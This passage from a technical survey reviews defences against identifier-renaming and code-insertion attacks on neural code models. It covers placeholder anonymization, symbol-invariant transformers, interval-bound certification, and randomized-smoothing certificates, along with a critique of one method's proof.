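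*Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2020) measured how much numbered placeholders help with variable misuse, the task of finding a wrongly used variable in a function and pointing to a correct replacement. With placeholders in place of all names, a transformer located and repaired 81.7% of the bugs in Python functions. Without the placeholders, given only the grammatical type of each node in the syntax tree, it repaired 32.4%.

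Placeholders can also be numbered at random instead of in order of appearance. *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, compares the two methods. The line `my_y = np.sin(my_x) + my_x` becomes `VAR1 = np.sin(VAR2) + VAR2` with ordered placeholders, but might become `VAR38 = np.sin(VAR801) + VAR801` with random ones. The pool of placeholders must be large enough for every variable in a program to get its own.

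Random placeholders give a weaker guarantee against renaming. Two renamed versions of a program may get different placeholders on a particular run, and the network may then answer differently. But each assignment of placeholders is equally likely for both versions, so the attacker's choice of names doesn't change the probability of any answer. A vote over many random copies uses this property. Random placeholders also avoid the shift that an unused declaration causes, since an extra variable doesn't affect the probabilities of the other variables' placeholders, but the extra statement itself may still affect the answer.

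When Chirkova and Troshin anonymized every name, models given random placeholders scored 0.7 to 2.8 points lower than models given ordered ones, across two tasks and two languages. That is a small loss in exchange for removing the attacker's control over the numbering.

### What names are worth on different tasks

How much performance drops when names are removed depends heavily on the task. The table gives Chirkova and Troshin's results for transformers trained and tested either with the original names or with placeholders for all of them. The scores are accuracy for variable misuse, F1 for function naming, and mean reciprocal rank for code completion.

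| Task | Python, names / placeholders | JavaScript, names / placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 81.6 / 81.7 | 75.6 / 78.5 |
| Code completion | 54.6 / 58.8 | 64.2 / 60.8 |
| Function naming | 35.7 / 25.3 | 24.6 / 13.7 |

Function naming scores fell by 29% to 45% when placeholders replaced names, because the words in a good function name often appear in the function's variable names. For a function that builds a dictionary of word counts, the network given the original names predicted `get dict`, close to the true name `get dictionary`, while the network given placeholders predicted `get all`.

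Replacing names with placeholders doesn't seem to hurt performance on variable misuse, but this is partly because the comparison was weak. The network with names had a limited vocabulary and replaced every name outside it with `UNK`, which affected about a quarter of the values in code completion. The placeholders avoided this problem, so they handled rare names better but lost the information in common ones.

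Chirkova and Troshin separated these effects in their second study by keeping frequent names and replacing only rare ones with placeholders. On Python variable misuse, accuracy rose from 81.9% with every name anonymized to 87.7% with the 10,000 most frequent names kept. On JavaScript, keeping the 1,000 most frequent names raised it from 78.8% to 83.1%. Common names therefore added about four to six points even for finding bugs, and more for code completion, up to 6.6 points for Python and 9.3 for JavaScript.

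This partial anonymization raises accuracy but loses the guarantee, because an attacker can still rename a variable to any of the frequent names. When Yefet and colleagues limited code2vec's vocabulary to 10,000 names and replaced the rest with `UNK`, only 6.6% of correct labels stayed correct under their renaming attack, hardly more than the 6.0% without the limit.

Averaging the predictions of two networks, one trained with names and one without, raised accuracy on Python variable misuse to 86.7%, compared with 82.8% for two networks trained with names. A misleading name can still change the average, because it can change the prediction of the network that uses names.

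### Networks that treat all names alike

A designer can build indifference to names into the network instead of changing the input. In *Renamer* (2023), Ankner, Renda and Carbin found that ordinary transformers do not become invariant to renaming even when trained on tasks where names make no difference. Their transformer is invariant to semantics-preserving variable renaming by design. On a CPU simulation task, where names carry no useful information, it made 24.8% to 52.8% fewer errors than an ordinary transformer.

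If the output also contains names, they should change along with the names in the input. If a programmer renames `x` to `count` in `x = x + 1`, a model that repairs the code should use `count` in its answer. This property is called equivariance, while invariance means that the output stays the same. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024), Işık, Cinbis and Gol approached equivariance by building each variable's embedding from a learned part, which all variables share and which marks them as variables, and a random part that tells it apart from the others. As with random placeholders, two random draws can lead to different answers, so this method doesn't guarantee equivariance on a given run.

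Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, removed the randomness. Their Symbol-Invariant Transformer makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each variable. In a variable's own stream, that variable gets a special "this one" embedding, and all other variables share an "other" embedding. The example line has two variables, so it has two streams:

- `if (THIS > 0) OTHER = false`, for `x`
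- `if (OTHER > 0) THIS = false`, for `y`

The streams contain no names at all. Renaming the variables can only change the order of the streams, and the order has no effect, because the network processes every stream with the same weights and combines them by averaging. To keep the variables distinguishable, it then restores each variable's own state at the positions where that variable occurs. Işık and Li prove that if $r$ permutes the interchangeable symbols and $M$ is the network, then

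$$M(r(x))=r(M(x)).$$

The theorem covers any renaming of the symbols the designer has declared interchangeable. It doesn't cover inserted code. Inserting an unused variable wouldn't renumber the other streams, but it would add a stream to the average, which could change the answer.

Işık and Li tested the network on logic formulas, not programs. In one test, they renamed the variables in the training data so that their first appearances in the solutions always followed the same order. A standard transformer came to depend on that order, and its share of correct propositional logic solutions on ordinary test formulas fell from 95.6% to 41.6%. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer scored 98.0% after the same training. A code model trained on `VAR1`, `VAR2` and so on in strict order could be similarly sensitive when an attacker shifts the numbers.

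A model can be correct without being consistent under renaming, though. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the propositional formulas with five variables but scored only 1.0% on a consistency measure, where 100% means that every renaming leads to the same solution. Many formulas have several valid solutions, so a model can switch between them without making an error. For a classifier with one right answer per program, inconsistency would mean that some answers were wrong.

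The extra streams take time and memory. With $S$ streams and $L$ tokens, attention computation grows as $SL^2$ instead of $L^2$. The overhead was manageable for ten variables, where the time per formula rose from 3.4 to 5.1 milliseconds, but Işık and Li consider it prohibitive for programs with hundreds of variables. The network also can't generate a name that has no stream, which rules out most code generation for now. A little further training can convert an existing transformer, but accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.6% on propositional logic with five variables.

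Invariance to other rewrites must be proved separately. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymC, a transformer whose output stays the same under certain changes in the order of statements. Without information about position, a transformer's attention treats its input as an unordered collection. SymC replaces ordinary positions with distances in the program dependence graph, which links statements whose order matters. In `x=2; y=4`, neither statement depends on the other, so swapping them changes neither the graph nor SymC's output.

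The proof covers automorphisms of this graph, which are rearrangements of the statements that map every dependence onto a dependence. Some harmless reorderings are not automorphisms. In `a=1; b=a; c=3`, moving `c=3` to the front preserves the program's behaviour, but the graph's only automorphism leaves every statement in place. The proof also does not cover renaming, although Pei and colleagues suggest the approach could extend to it. Dead code is harder to include because their framework requires every transformation to have an inverse, and they argue that insertions and deletions do not meet this requirement.

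On reordered programs, which its proof covers, SymC kept its F1 of 36.3 for function naming and never changed an answer, while GPT-4 changed 43% of its answers and CodeLlama 18%. On a wider set of rewrites that included renaming and went beyond the proof, CodeLlama scored 10% higher than SymC. Pei and colleagues attribute this to CodeLlama's extensive training on text and code, which helps it choose function names.

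### Repairing names before prediction

Other defences try to keep useful names and replace only the suspicious ones. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed that renaming attacks often produce odd names. One attack, for example, changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and `copy` to `create`. They asked GPT-4 to rate the naturalness of attacked programs from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.2 for the MHM attack and 1.9 for ALERT, which is meant to choose natural names.

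Their defence, EP-Shield, is a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on about 50,000 of these ratings and 46,000 examples of repaired code. It works in two steps:

1. Rate the naturalness of the incoming program, and treat a score below a set threshold as a sign of attack.
2. Replace the names that don't fit their role, and pass the repaired program to the original model.

Mu and colleagues report defence success rates of about 99% for clone detection, 95% for vulnerability detection and 90% for code summarization, and more than 85% against attack patterns that EP-Shield had not seen in training. These rates are far higher than those of adversarial fine-tuning on similar encoders, and EP-Shield does not require retraining the original model.

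But EP-Shield doesn't map all renamed versions of a program to the same form, so the two-line proof doesn't apply. Two versions may receive different repairs, or one may pass as natural and receive none. The attacks in these tests also didn't use EP-Shield's score. An attacker who did could discard any name that scored badly, and some existing attacks already produce a few programs with the top score.

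*Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, 2025) used a tool called SCoPE2 to standardize all code before it reached a vulnerability detector. This made the detector more resistant to attacks on identifiers but lowered its overall accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning did better in the same study, restoring accuracy under attack to about its level on clean code. The loss from standardization is consistent with the code2vec results, where hiding names only at test time lowered accuracy the most.

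Restoring names can also lower accuracy when the model already works well without them. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven language models translate obfuscated programs into Python, either directly or after the same model had tried to restore the code. For six of the seven, restoration lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. With GPT-4.1, it fixed 69.8% of the translations that obfuscation had broken, but it broke 8.4% of those that had still passed. About nine in ten translations passed their tests without restoration, so the 8.4% applied to a much larger group than the 69.8%.

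### Current models on code without names

Large language models learn from code with ordinary names, so anonymizing their input both removes information and makes the text unfamiliar, as it did with code2vec. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect on summaries of two kinds of Python code. ClassEval contains classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests. GPT-4o graded the summaries from 0 to 100. The table gives the grades with the original names and after obfuscation.

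| Model | ClassEval, whole classes | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 / 58.7 | 73.4 / 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 / 72.1 | 87.7 / 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 / 76.7 | 83.6 / 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 / 66.4 | 77.5 / 78.2 |

Summaries of whole classes lost between 11 and 29 points. GPT-4o recognized Minesweeper from the original code of a class that implements it. Without names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. The contest solutions lost at most 5.6 points, probably because their variable names conveyed little to begin with. These have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval, and the purpose is clear from the algorithm itself.

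Predicting a program's output should not require names, yet accuracy on this task also fell, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. Le, Pham and colleagues suspect that familiar names help models recall code they have memorized. Missing information can't explain this loss, so training on anonymized code might recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for code2vec.

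Some newer models lose much less on tasks that concern only behaviour, as Gemini 3 Pro did when Spiess and colleagues gave it irrelevant names. Wen, Guo and colleagues tested translation under five kinds of obfuscation, two of which replaced identifiers with meaningless names. Averaged over all five, GPT-4.1 fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. For the stronger models, a preprocessing step that removes names could therefore provide its guarantee with only a small loss in performance on such tasks.

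Removing names may even help when false alarms are the main concern. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that language models still recognized most algorithm implementations in code with random identifiers. It suggests that precision can improve because a method called `sort` that doesn't implement bubble sort can no longer mislead the model.

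## Can robustness to program rewrites be proved for a trained network?

If a network never receives identifier names, renaming can't change its answer, whatever its weights are. Another kind of proof is needed if the network does receive names or if an attacker can add code. Running the network on every allowed rewrite would prove robustness, but there are usually too many rewrites to run. A verifier can instead handle them all at once by enclosing the embeddings of every rewritten input in one simple shape. It then works out which outputs the network could produce from any point in that shape and checks that the correct answer always scores highest.

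The shape usually contains points that match no real program. The proof still holds if the network is also right at those points. If it is wrong at one of them, the result is inconclusive, because an attacker may be unable to reach that point.

### Bounding one neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a box as its shape. It keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network and computes them layer by layer. Suppose a variable may be called `count` or `total`, with embeddings (1, 1) and (2, 2), and one neuron computes

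$$z=\max(0,\ 2x_1-2x_2+1).$$

Both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The sum inside the brackets is largest when $x_1$ is at its highest and $x_2$ at its lowest, which gives 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. It is smallest in the opposite case, 2 − 4 + 1 = −1. Replacing negative values with zero turns this range into 0 to 3. For a whole layer with weights $W$, bias $b$ and inputs between $l$ and $u$, the same reasoning gives

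$$l'=W^+l+W^-u+b,\qquad u'=W^+u+W^-l+b$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones.

If the model reports a bug when $z$ exceeds 4, IBP has proved that neither name triggers a report. If the threshold is 2, the proof fails even though both names give $z=1$, because the box includes the corner (2, 1), where $z$ is 3. Neither name has that embedding. IBP then uses this overestimate to compute the next layer's bounds, which adds further overestimation.

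The bounds are simple functions of the weights, so training can also use gradients to tighten them. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst rewrite an attack has found, which is at most the true maximum, while IBP training minimises an upper bound on that maximum.

### Word substitutions

Two teams brought IBP from images to text in 2019. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace each word in a film review with any of up to eight similar words, which gives the median review $10^{31}$ versions. They put a box around the embeddings allowed at each position and derived interval rules for attention and for the multiplications inside an LSTM.

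After IBP training, a convolutional network was certifiably correct on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. A genetic search for damaging words left it correct on 75.0%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Training took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the attack. When the same network was trained with data augmentation instead, it kept 35.2% accuracy under attack, but IBP could certify only 0.3%, so IBP is of little use on a network that wasn't trained for it.

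Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered an attacker who can change only a few symbols, up to a budget $\delta$. A box at every position would be far too big, since it would include texts with all their symbols changed. They instead list the texts with a single replacement and move each one $\delta$ times as far from the original. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes that two replacements at different positions make to the embeddings of a text $x$. The text with both replacements is then

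$$x+d_1+d_2=\tfrac12(x+2d_1)+\tfrac12(x+2d_2),$$

which is halfway between two of the moved points. The convex shape that has the moved points as its corners therefore contains every text within the budget. The verifier passes each corner through the first layer and uses intervals from there on.

The networks and budgets were small enough that every allowed text could also be checked one by one. The table shows results for single sentences from film reviews with up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. HotFlip is an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements.

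| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy over all allowed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training scored slightly higher than IBP under the attack, but the exhaustive check found errors on most of the sentences that had survived it. The gap between the attack and the exhaustive check was much smaller for synonyms, 76.8% against 74.6%, where a sentence had at most 5,136 versions instead of 1.4 million. The sets of rewrites are far larger for adversarially trained models of code, and their robustness has been tested with attacks of the same general kind as HotFlip, so their true robust accuracy could be well below the measured figures.

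### Transformations written as rules

Synonyms and typos leave a text's length unchanged, but an attacker on a program can also insert statements. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the user describe the attacker in a small language. A specification is a list

$$S=\{(T_1,\delta_1),\dots,(T_n,\delta_n)\},\qquad T_i=(\varphi_i,f_i)$$

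where $\varphi_i$ decides which stretches of text a rule matches, $f_i$ gives the possible replacements, and $\delta_i$ is the number of times the attacker may use the rule. Two matches may not overlap. A rule for deleting filler words matches `the` or `is` and replaces it with nothing. A rule for code could match `{` and replace it with `{ int t = 0;`.

Their training method, A3T, divides the rules into two groups. The user decides which rules go in which group. For each training text, A3T then takes three steps:

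1. Search for the most damaging texts that the first group of rules can produce, either with HotFlip or by trying them all.
2. Around each of these texts, enclose everything the second group can produce, using the stretched shape of Huang and colleagues, and compute the IBP bound on the loss.
3. Train on the highest of these bounds.

A3T has to search over insertions and deletions because IBP needs inputs of a fixed length. It uses IBP for substitutions, where bounding works well. The resulting loss may be too low, because the search missed a stronger attack, or too high, because the box was too large. A3T therefore produces no certificates, and Zhang and colleagues measured robustness by running the trained networks on every allowed text.

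After normal training, a network classified 42.4% of film-review sentences correctly under every combination of up to two deletions, two duplicated words and two synonyms. Training with HotFlip raised this to 51.0%, and A3T with full search raised it to 59.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 82.4% with normal training to 81.2% with HotFlip and 77.7% with A3T. It can fall much further when training bounds every rule. In a test with one typo and one swap of adjacent characters, clean accuracy was 77.0% after normal training, 70.2% after A3T with full search, and 58.8% after training with bounds alone.

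### Enclosing the states of an LSTM

The same team's next method, ARC, can certify robustness even when a rewrite changes the input's length. It is described in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021). An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size list of numbers, its state. Two rewrites of different lengths therefore end in states of the same size, so one box can contain both.

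In ARC's example, a text begins `to the movie`. The attacker may delete either `to` or `the`, and may replace `movie` with `film` or `movies`, which allows nine versions. After the first two words, the LSTM has read `to the` if the attacker deleted nothing, and either `to` or `the` otherwise. ARC keeps one box for each case. From each box it then reads `movie`, and separately reads a box that contains `film` and `movies`. The resulting four boxes cover all nine versions. If the text ended here, the verifier would merge them and check the answer.

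In general, let $H_j^S$ be the box of states after $j$ words of the original text, when the attacker has used exactly the edits counted in $S$. Then

$$H_j^{S}=\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j,\,H_{j-1}^{S})\ \sqcup\ \bigsqcup_{k}\mathrm{LSTM}\big(f_k(x_{j-s_k+1}\dots x_j),\,H_{j-s_k}^{S-k}\big).$$

The first term covers texts in which word $j$ is unchanged. The others cover texts in which rule $k$ has just replaced the last $s_k$ words, and $S-k$ is the same count with one fewer use of that rule. The symbol $\sqcup$ means the smallest box that contains both sides. For a fixed budget, the computation grows linearly with the length of the text. But merging loses precision. If a number lies between 1 and 2 in one box and between 10 and 12 in another, the merged box allows any value from 1 to 12.

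The table gives results for LSTMs on sentences from film reviews. The attacker may use each of the two rules up to twice.

| Rules | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy over all allowed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete filler words, use synonyms | Normal | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate words, use synonyms | Normal | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
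| | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Delete filler words, duplicate words | Normal | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

Training with ARC lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4.4 points, and certified robustness was 4.5 to 8.6 points below actual robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit for the second pair of rules from two uses to five, without retraining, they could still certify 41.7% of sentences, some of which had around $10^{10}$ versions.

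They also certified Tree-LSTMs, which read the grammatical tree of a sentence and so most resemble the models that read syntax trees of programs. The results were weaker. On a task with five possible ratings, clean accuracy fell from 50.3% to about 46%, and certified accuracy was between 17.1% and 30.9%.

All the accuracy figures for IBP, A3T and ARC are on English text. None is on source code.

### Enumerating the renamings of a small graph

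Bielik and Vechev suggested a way to prove predictions about code. Their type-inference method deletes edges from the program graph until only a few nodes can influence each prediction. In some cases so little is left that a verifier could try every valid renaming. If one variable name remains and the network's vocabulary has 10,000 names, that takes 10,000 runs. Such a proof is exact because it checks every renaming instead of using boxes, which overestimate. But each further name multiplies the number of runs by about 10,000, so the proposal depends on how far the graph shrinks.

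It also works better for renaming than for added code. Renaming can't restore a deleted edge. Added code is harder to handle because a new expression can add nodes that the remaining kinds of edge connect to the prediction, and there are many possible expressions.

Bielik and Vechev presented this as an extension of their method but did not report how many predictions it could prove robust. For larger graphs, they pointed to the 2019 IBP methods, but said that applying these precisely to realistic networks was an open problem.

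### What makes programs harder than sentences

Replacing a word in a review changes one position, whereas renaming a variable changes every place where the program uses it. If a verifier puts a separate box at each position, the boxes for `array[j] > array[j+1]` also cover comparisons between two different arrays, which no renaming can produce. The rules of A3T and ARC match separate stretches of text, so they also can't require two uses to receive the same new name, unless a single rule matches the whole program and lists every renaming.

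The stretched shape of Huang and colleagues could be adapted so that each corner represents renaming a variable everywhere it is used. With three variables and 10,000 names, the verifier would have to evaluate the first layer about 30,000 times. After that layer, it would return to using separate intervals, which don't record that the uses change together.

A second difficulty is that a variable can take almost any name, so its box has to cover nearly the whole embedding table, whereas Jia and colleagues allowed eight similar words. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that if the attacker may put any symbol at any position, the boxes contain every text of that length, and verification becomes impossible. The size of the box matters even for synonyms. When Huang and colleagues used embeddings that place synonyms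 closer together, the share of examples that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%.

Inserting a token shifts every later token one position to the right. If the attacker adds one token at the start of `if (x > 0) y = false`, the third position holds `(` instead of `x`. Boxes that allowed for this would have to cover both the original token at each position and the one shifted into its place. ARC avoids this problem, but only for networks that process tokens in sequence.

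Finally, the overestimates build up with depth. If each layer doubled the width of the intervals, CodeBERT's twelve layers would make them 4,096 times as wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable certificate for BERT, the language model CodeBERT's design is based on, because its bounds grow exponentially with depth. An LSTM has few layers but applies them again for every token. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies networks that read text in images, found that the loss of precision compounds as the text gets longer. A function with several hundred tokens would be much harder to certify than the sentences on which ARC did well.

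### Certificates for a number of edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues took another approach that allows insertions. They measure change by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Their method, LipsLev, computes a bound $G$ on how much a single edit can change the gap between two classes' scores. If the correct class leads by a margin $g$, fewer than $g/G$ edits can't change the prediction. For a convolutional network, $G$ is a product of one factor per layer, computed from the weights.

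In a normally trained network this product is too large to be useful. On film-review sentences, one such network had a clean accuracy of 87.2% and a $G$ of 129, and LipsLev could certify none of its answers. Dividing each layer's output by its factor during training keeps $G$ at 1 or below, but clean accuracy fell to 66.6%, with 7.2% of answers certified for one edit. The best results on news articles were 74.8% clean accuracy, 38.8% certified for one edit and 13.9% for two. Trying all single edits showed that 62.1% of answers were robust to one, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of these. It took about a hundredth of a second per article, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

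Many program rewrites need more than two character edits. Renaming a variable from `array` to `ttypes` takes six edits per use, and adding `int upperhexdigits;`, the declaration that made code2vec mispredict, takes 19. A bug detector certified for single-character edits would also have to produce the same output after `>` changes to `>=`, even where that change introduces a bug.

### The size of network that can be certified

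*LipNeXt* (2026) gives deterministic certificates for image classifiers with billions of parameters, so the number of parameters is no longer the main obstacle. Its architecture is built so that the output can't change faster than the input. Language models, however, use ordinary transformers, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that no finite constant like $G$ exists for these. They add that the tokenizer is another obstacle, because it groups characters into tokens before they reach the network and one edit can change the grouping.

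For transformers that process language, proofs have covered much smaller networks or narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies what individual attention heads do, not the model's answers. In the two-layer network BERT-tiny, bounds over even a very small ball around each embedding were too loose to tell two heads apart, but bounds over a shape fitted to actual paraphrases did separate them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2. It replaces one mechanism in the network with a short symbolic program and proves properties of the result over 1,280 prompts, but it does not verify the unmodified GPT-2. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) seeks tighter bounds for transformers by optimizing over the softmax exactly.

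Deterministic certificates for text classifiers with ordinary inputs have mostly covered networks with one or a few layers, far fewer than CodeBERT has. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) certifies models of code against renamed identifiers, but its certificates are probabilistic. They come from a vote over the model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the program, so the method doesn't need to bound the outputs of the network's layers.

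## What does voting over randomly renamed copies certify?

Unlike interval proofs, randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers on many randomly altered copies of an input. It returns the most common answer, so an attacker has to change the network's answer on enough of the copies to change the result.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this kind of vote, using images with Gaussian noise added to their pixels. The guarantee assumes nothing about the network's architecture, so it also applies to networks too large for interval proofs. Gaussian noise doesn't suit identifiers, because a name can't change by a small amount, but *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form of the method that doesn't need Gaussian noise. Randomly altering the original input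 produces one distribution of copies, and randomly altering the attacked input produces another. The closer these two distributions are, the less the attack can change the vote.

### Erasing part of the input

One way to make the distributions overlap is to erase most of the input, as Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, did with images. From an image with $h$ pixels, each copy keeps $k$ pixels chosen at random and replaces the others with a symbol that means "no information". Suppose an attacker changes $r$ pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is the same whether it comes from the original image or the attacked one, so the network gives the same answer. The attack can affect only copies that keep at least one changed pixel, and their share is

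$$\beta=1-\frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ pixels from the unchanged ones, divided by the number of ways to choose $k$ from all $h$.

Let $p$ be the share of copies of the original image that the network labels correctly. Split it into $a$, for copies that hide every changed pixel, and $b$, for copies that show at least one. The attack can't affect the first group, and the second is at most $\beta$, so the share of correct answers after the attack is

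$$p'\ \ge\ a\ =\ p-b\ \ge\ p-\beta.$$

If $p-\beta$ is above one half, the correct label keeps its majority. There are too many possible copies to run them all, so the method samples copies at random and replaces $p$ with a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

The choice of $k$ trades accuracy against protection. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept 45 pixels per copy and reached about 97% accuracy. They could certify at least half of the images against any change to eight pixels. When they kept only five pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%.

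Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, did the same with words, using a network trained on masked text. On news articles with 90% of the words masked, accuracy was 91.1%, and they reported certifying more than half of the texts against changes to any five words. Film-review sentences were harder because a single word can determine whether a review is positive. Accuracy was 83.3% with 70% of the words masked and 49.6% with 90% masked. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to systems that rank documents in search results.

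### A certificate for renamed identifiers

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* introduces ENBECOME, which adapts the vote to programs and needs no retraining. In one example, CodeBERT correctly reports a defect in a C function. Renaming the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState` makes it miss the defect. To prevent this, ENBECOME makes 100 copies of the incoming program. In each copy it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them. For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`, with the same change everywhere the name occurs. The model then votes on the copies.

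The certificate uses the formula for $\beta$, but $h$ is now the number of identifiers and $r$ the number that the attacker renames. Let $\underline{g}$ and $\overline{g}$ be the lower and upper confidence bounds on the share of copies that get the correct answer. ENBECOME certifies the answer against $r$ renamings if

$$\underline{g}-\beta\,\overline{g}>0.5.$$

Suppose a program has seven identifiers, $k=1$, and the two bounds are 0.95 and 0.99. Then $\beta=r/7$:

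| Renamed identifiers $r$ | $\beta$ | $\underline{g}-\beta\,\overline{g}$ | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.809 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.667 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.526 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.384 | No |

The certified radius is therefore three. With $k=6$, a single renaming gives $\beta=6/7$, and the left side of the condition falls to 0.10, so the same vote certifies nothing.

### Gaps between the proof and the method

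The result depends on $k$, which *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* defines in two ways. In the proof, $k$ is the number of identifiers left visible while the rest are masked, but in the description of the method it is the number that ENBECOME perturbs, about 90% of the total. The positive radii in the paper must come from the first definition. For one renaming, $\beta$ equals $k/h$, where $h$ is the total number of identifiers. Under the second definition $\beta$ would be about 0.9, and even a unanimous vote would fail the test.

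But the proof also requires erasing the other identifiers, and ENBECOME only edits them. Suppose an attacker renames `size` to `shape`. If a copy replaces the name with a blank symbol, the original and attacked programs become identical. If it inserts a `Q` instead, one program might contain `siQze` and the other `shaQpe`. The model receives different inputs and may give different answers. Heavier editing leaves fewer traces of the old name, but even replacing every character preserves the name's length.

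The theorem therefore doesn't cover ENBECOME's copies. The reported radii combine a formula for erased names with votes on edited names, so they are not certificates for the system in the experiments. A proof for edited names would require calculating how much the two distributions of copies overlap, and for names as different as `array` and `ttypes` the overlap could be very small.

Replacing each selected identifier with a placeholder that doesn't depend on its name would fix this problem, but it might lower accuracy by removing information that a slightly misspelled name can still carry. Code2vec lost accuracy when names were hidden only at test time, and Zeng and colleagues trained on masked text to avoid this kind of loss. A version of ENBECOME with a valid proof therefore might not stay as accurate without retraining.

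The proof also wrongly assumes that $b$, the share of copies that are both correct and show a renamed identifier, is at most $\beta p$. That holds only if copies showing those identifiers are no more likely than others to be correct. For example, a program might have eleven identifiers, with one visible in each copy. If the model is right when any of nine identifiers is visible and wrong for the other two, then $p=9/11$. Ignoring sampling error, ENBECOME's formula gives $9/11-(4/11)(9/11)=0.52$ for four renamings and certifies the answer. But if the attacker renames four of the nine helpful identifiers and makes the model wrong on each, only five of the eleven possible copies remain correct, and the majority changes.

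Levine and Feizi's condition subtracts all of $\beta$, so it correctly certifies no more than three renamings in this example. Zeng and colleagues multiply $\beta$ by the probability that a copy is correct given that it shows a changed word, which makes their theorem valid. In practice they replace that probability with the overall share of correct copies. They found the two values close when they picked the changed words at random, but an attacker can pick the worst ones. The error matters little when the vote is nearly unanimous. In the example with seven identifiers, ENBECOME's condition and Levine and Feizi's both give a radius of three.

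The reported radius may also be one too high. As described, the algorithm raises $r$ until the condition fails and then returns that value, which would be four in the example with seven identifiers. The guarantee of a right answer accordingly covers fewer than $r$ renamings in the text, but up to $r$ in the abstract. If the experiments returned the first value that failed, every positive radius should be one lower.

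### How large are the reported radii?

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* reports that CodeBERT has an average radius of 1.63 on defect detection, where programs average 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 on clone detection, where they average 8.20. The share of identifiers covered by the radius, calculated for each program and then averaged, is 29% for defect detection and 31% for clone detection. A later table lists a radius of 1.85 and a share of 22% for CodeBERT on defect detection, without explaining the difference.

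Some programs may have a radius of three and others zero, so an average radius of 1.63 doesn't guarantee that every program is protected against one renaming. The abstract nevertheless says that changes to no more than 1.63 identifiers are "provably ineffective".

The paper describes a share of 100% as the ideal, but the vote can't reach it while any names stay visible. With 100 copies and the error probability of 0.001 that ENBECOME uses, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.933. Since $\beta$ is at least $r/h$, a valid certificate can cover at most about 43% of the identifiers. This limit approaches 50% as the number of copies grows.

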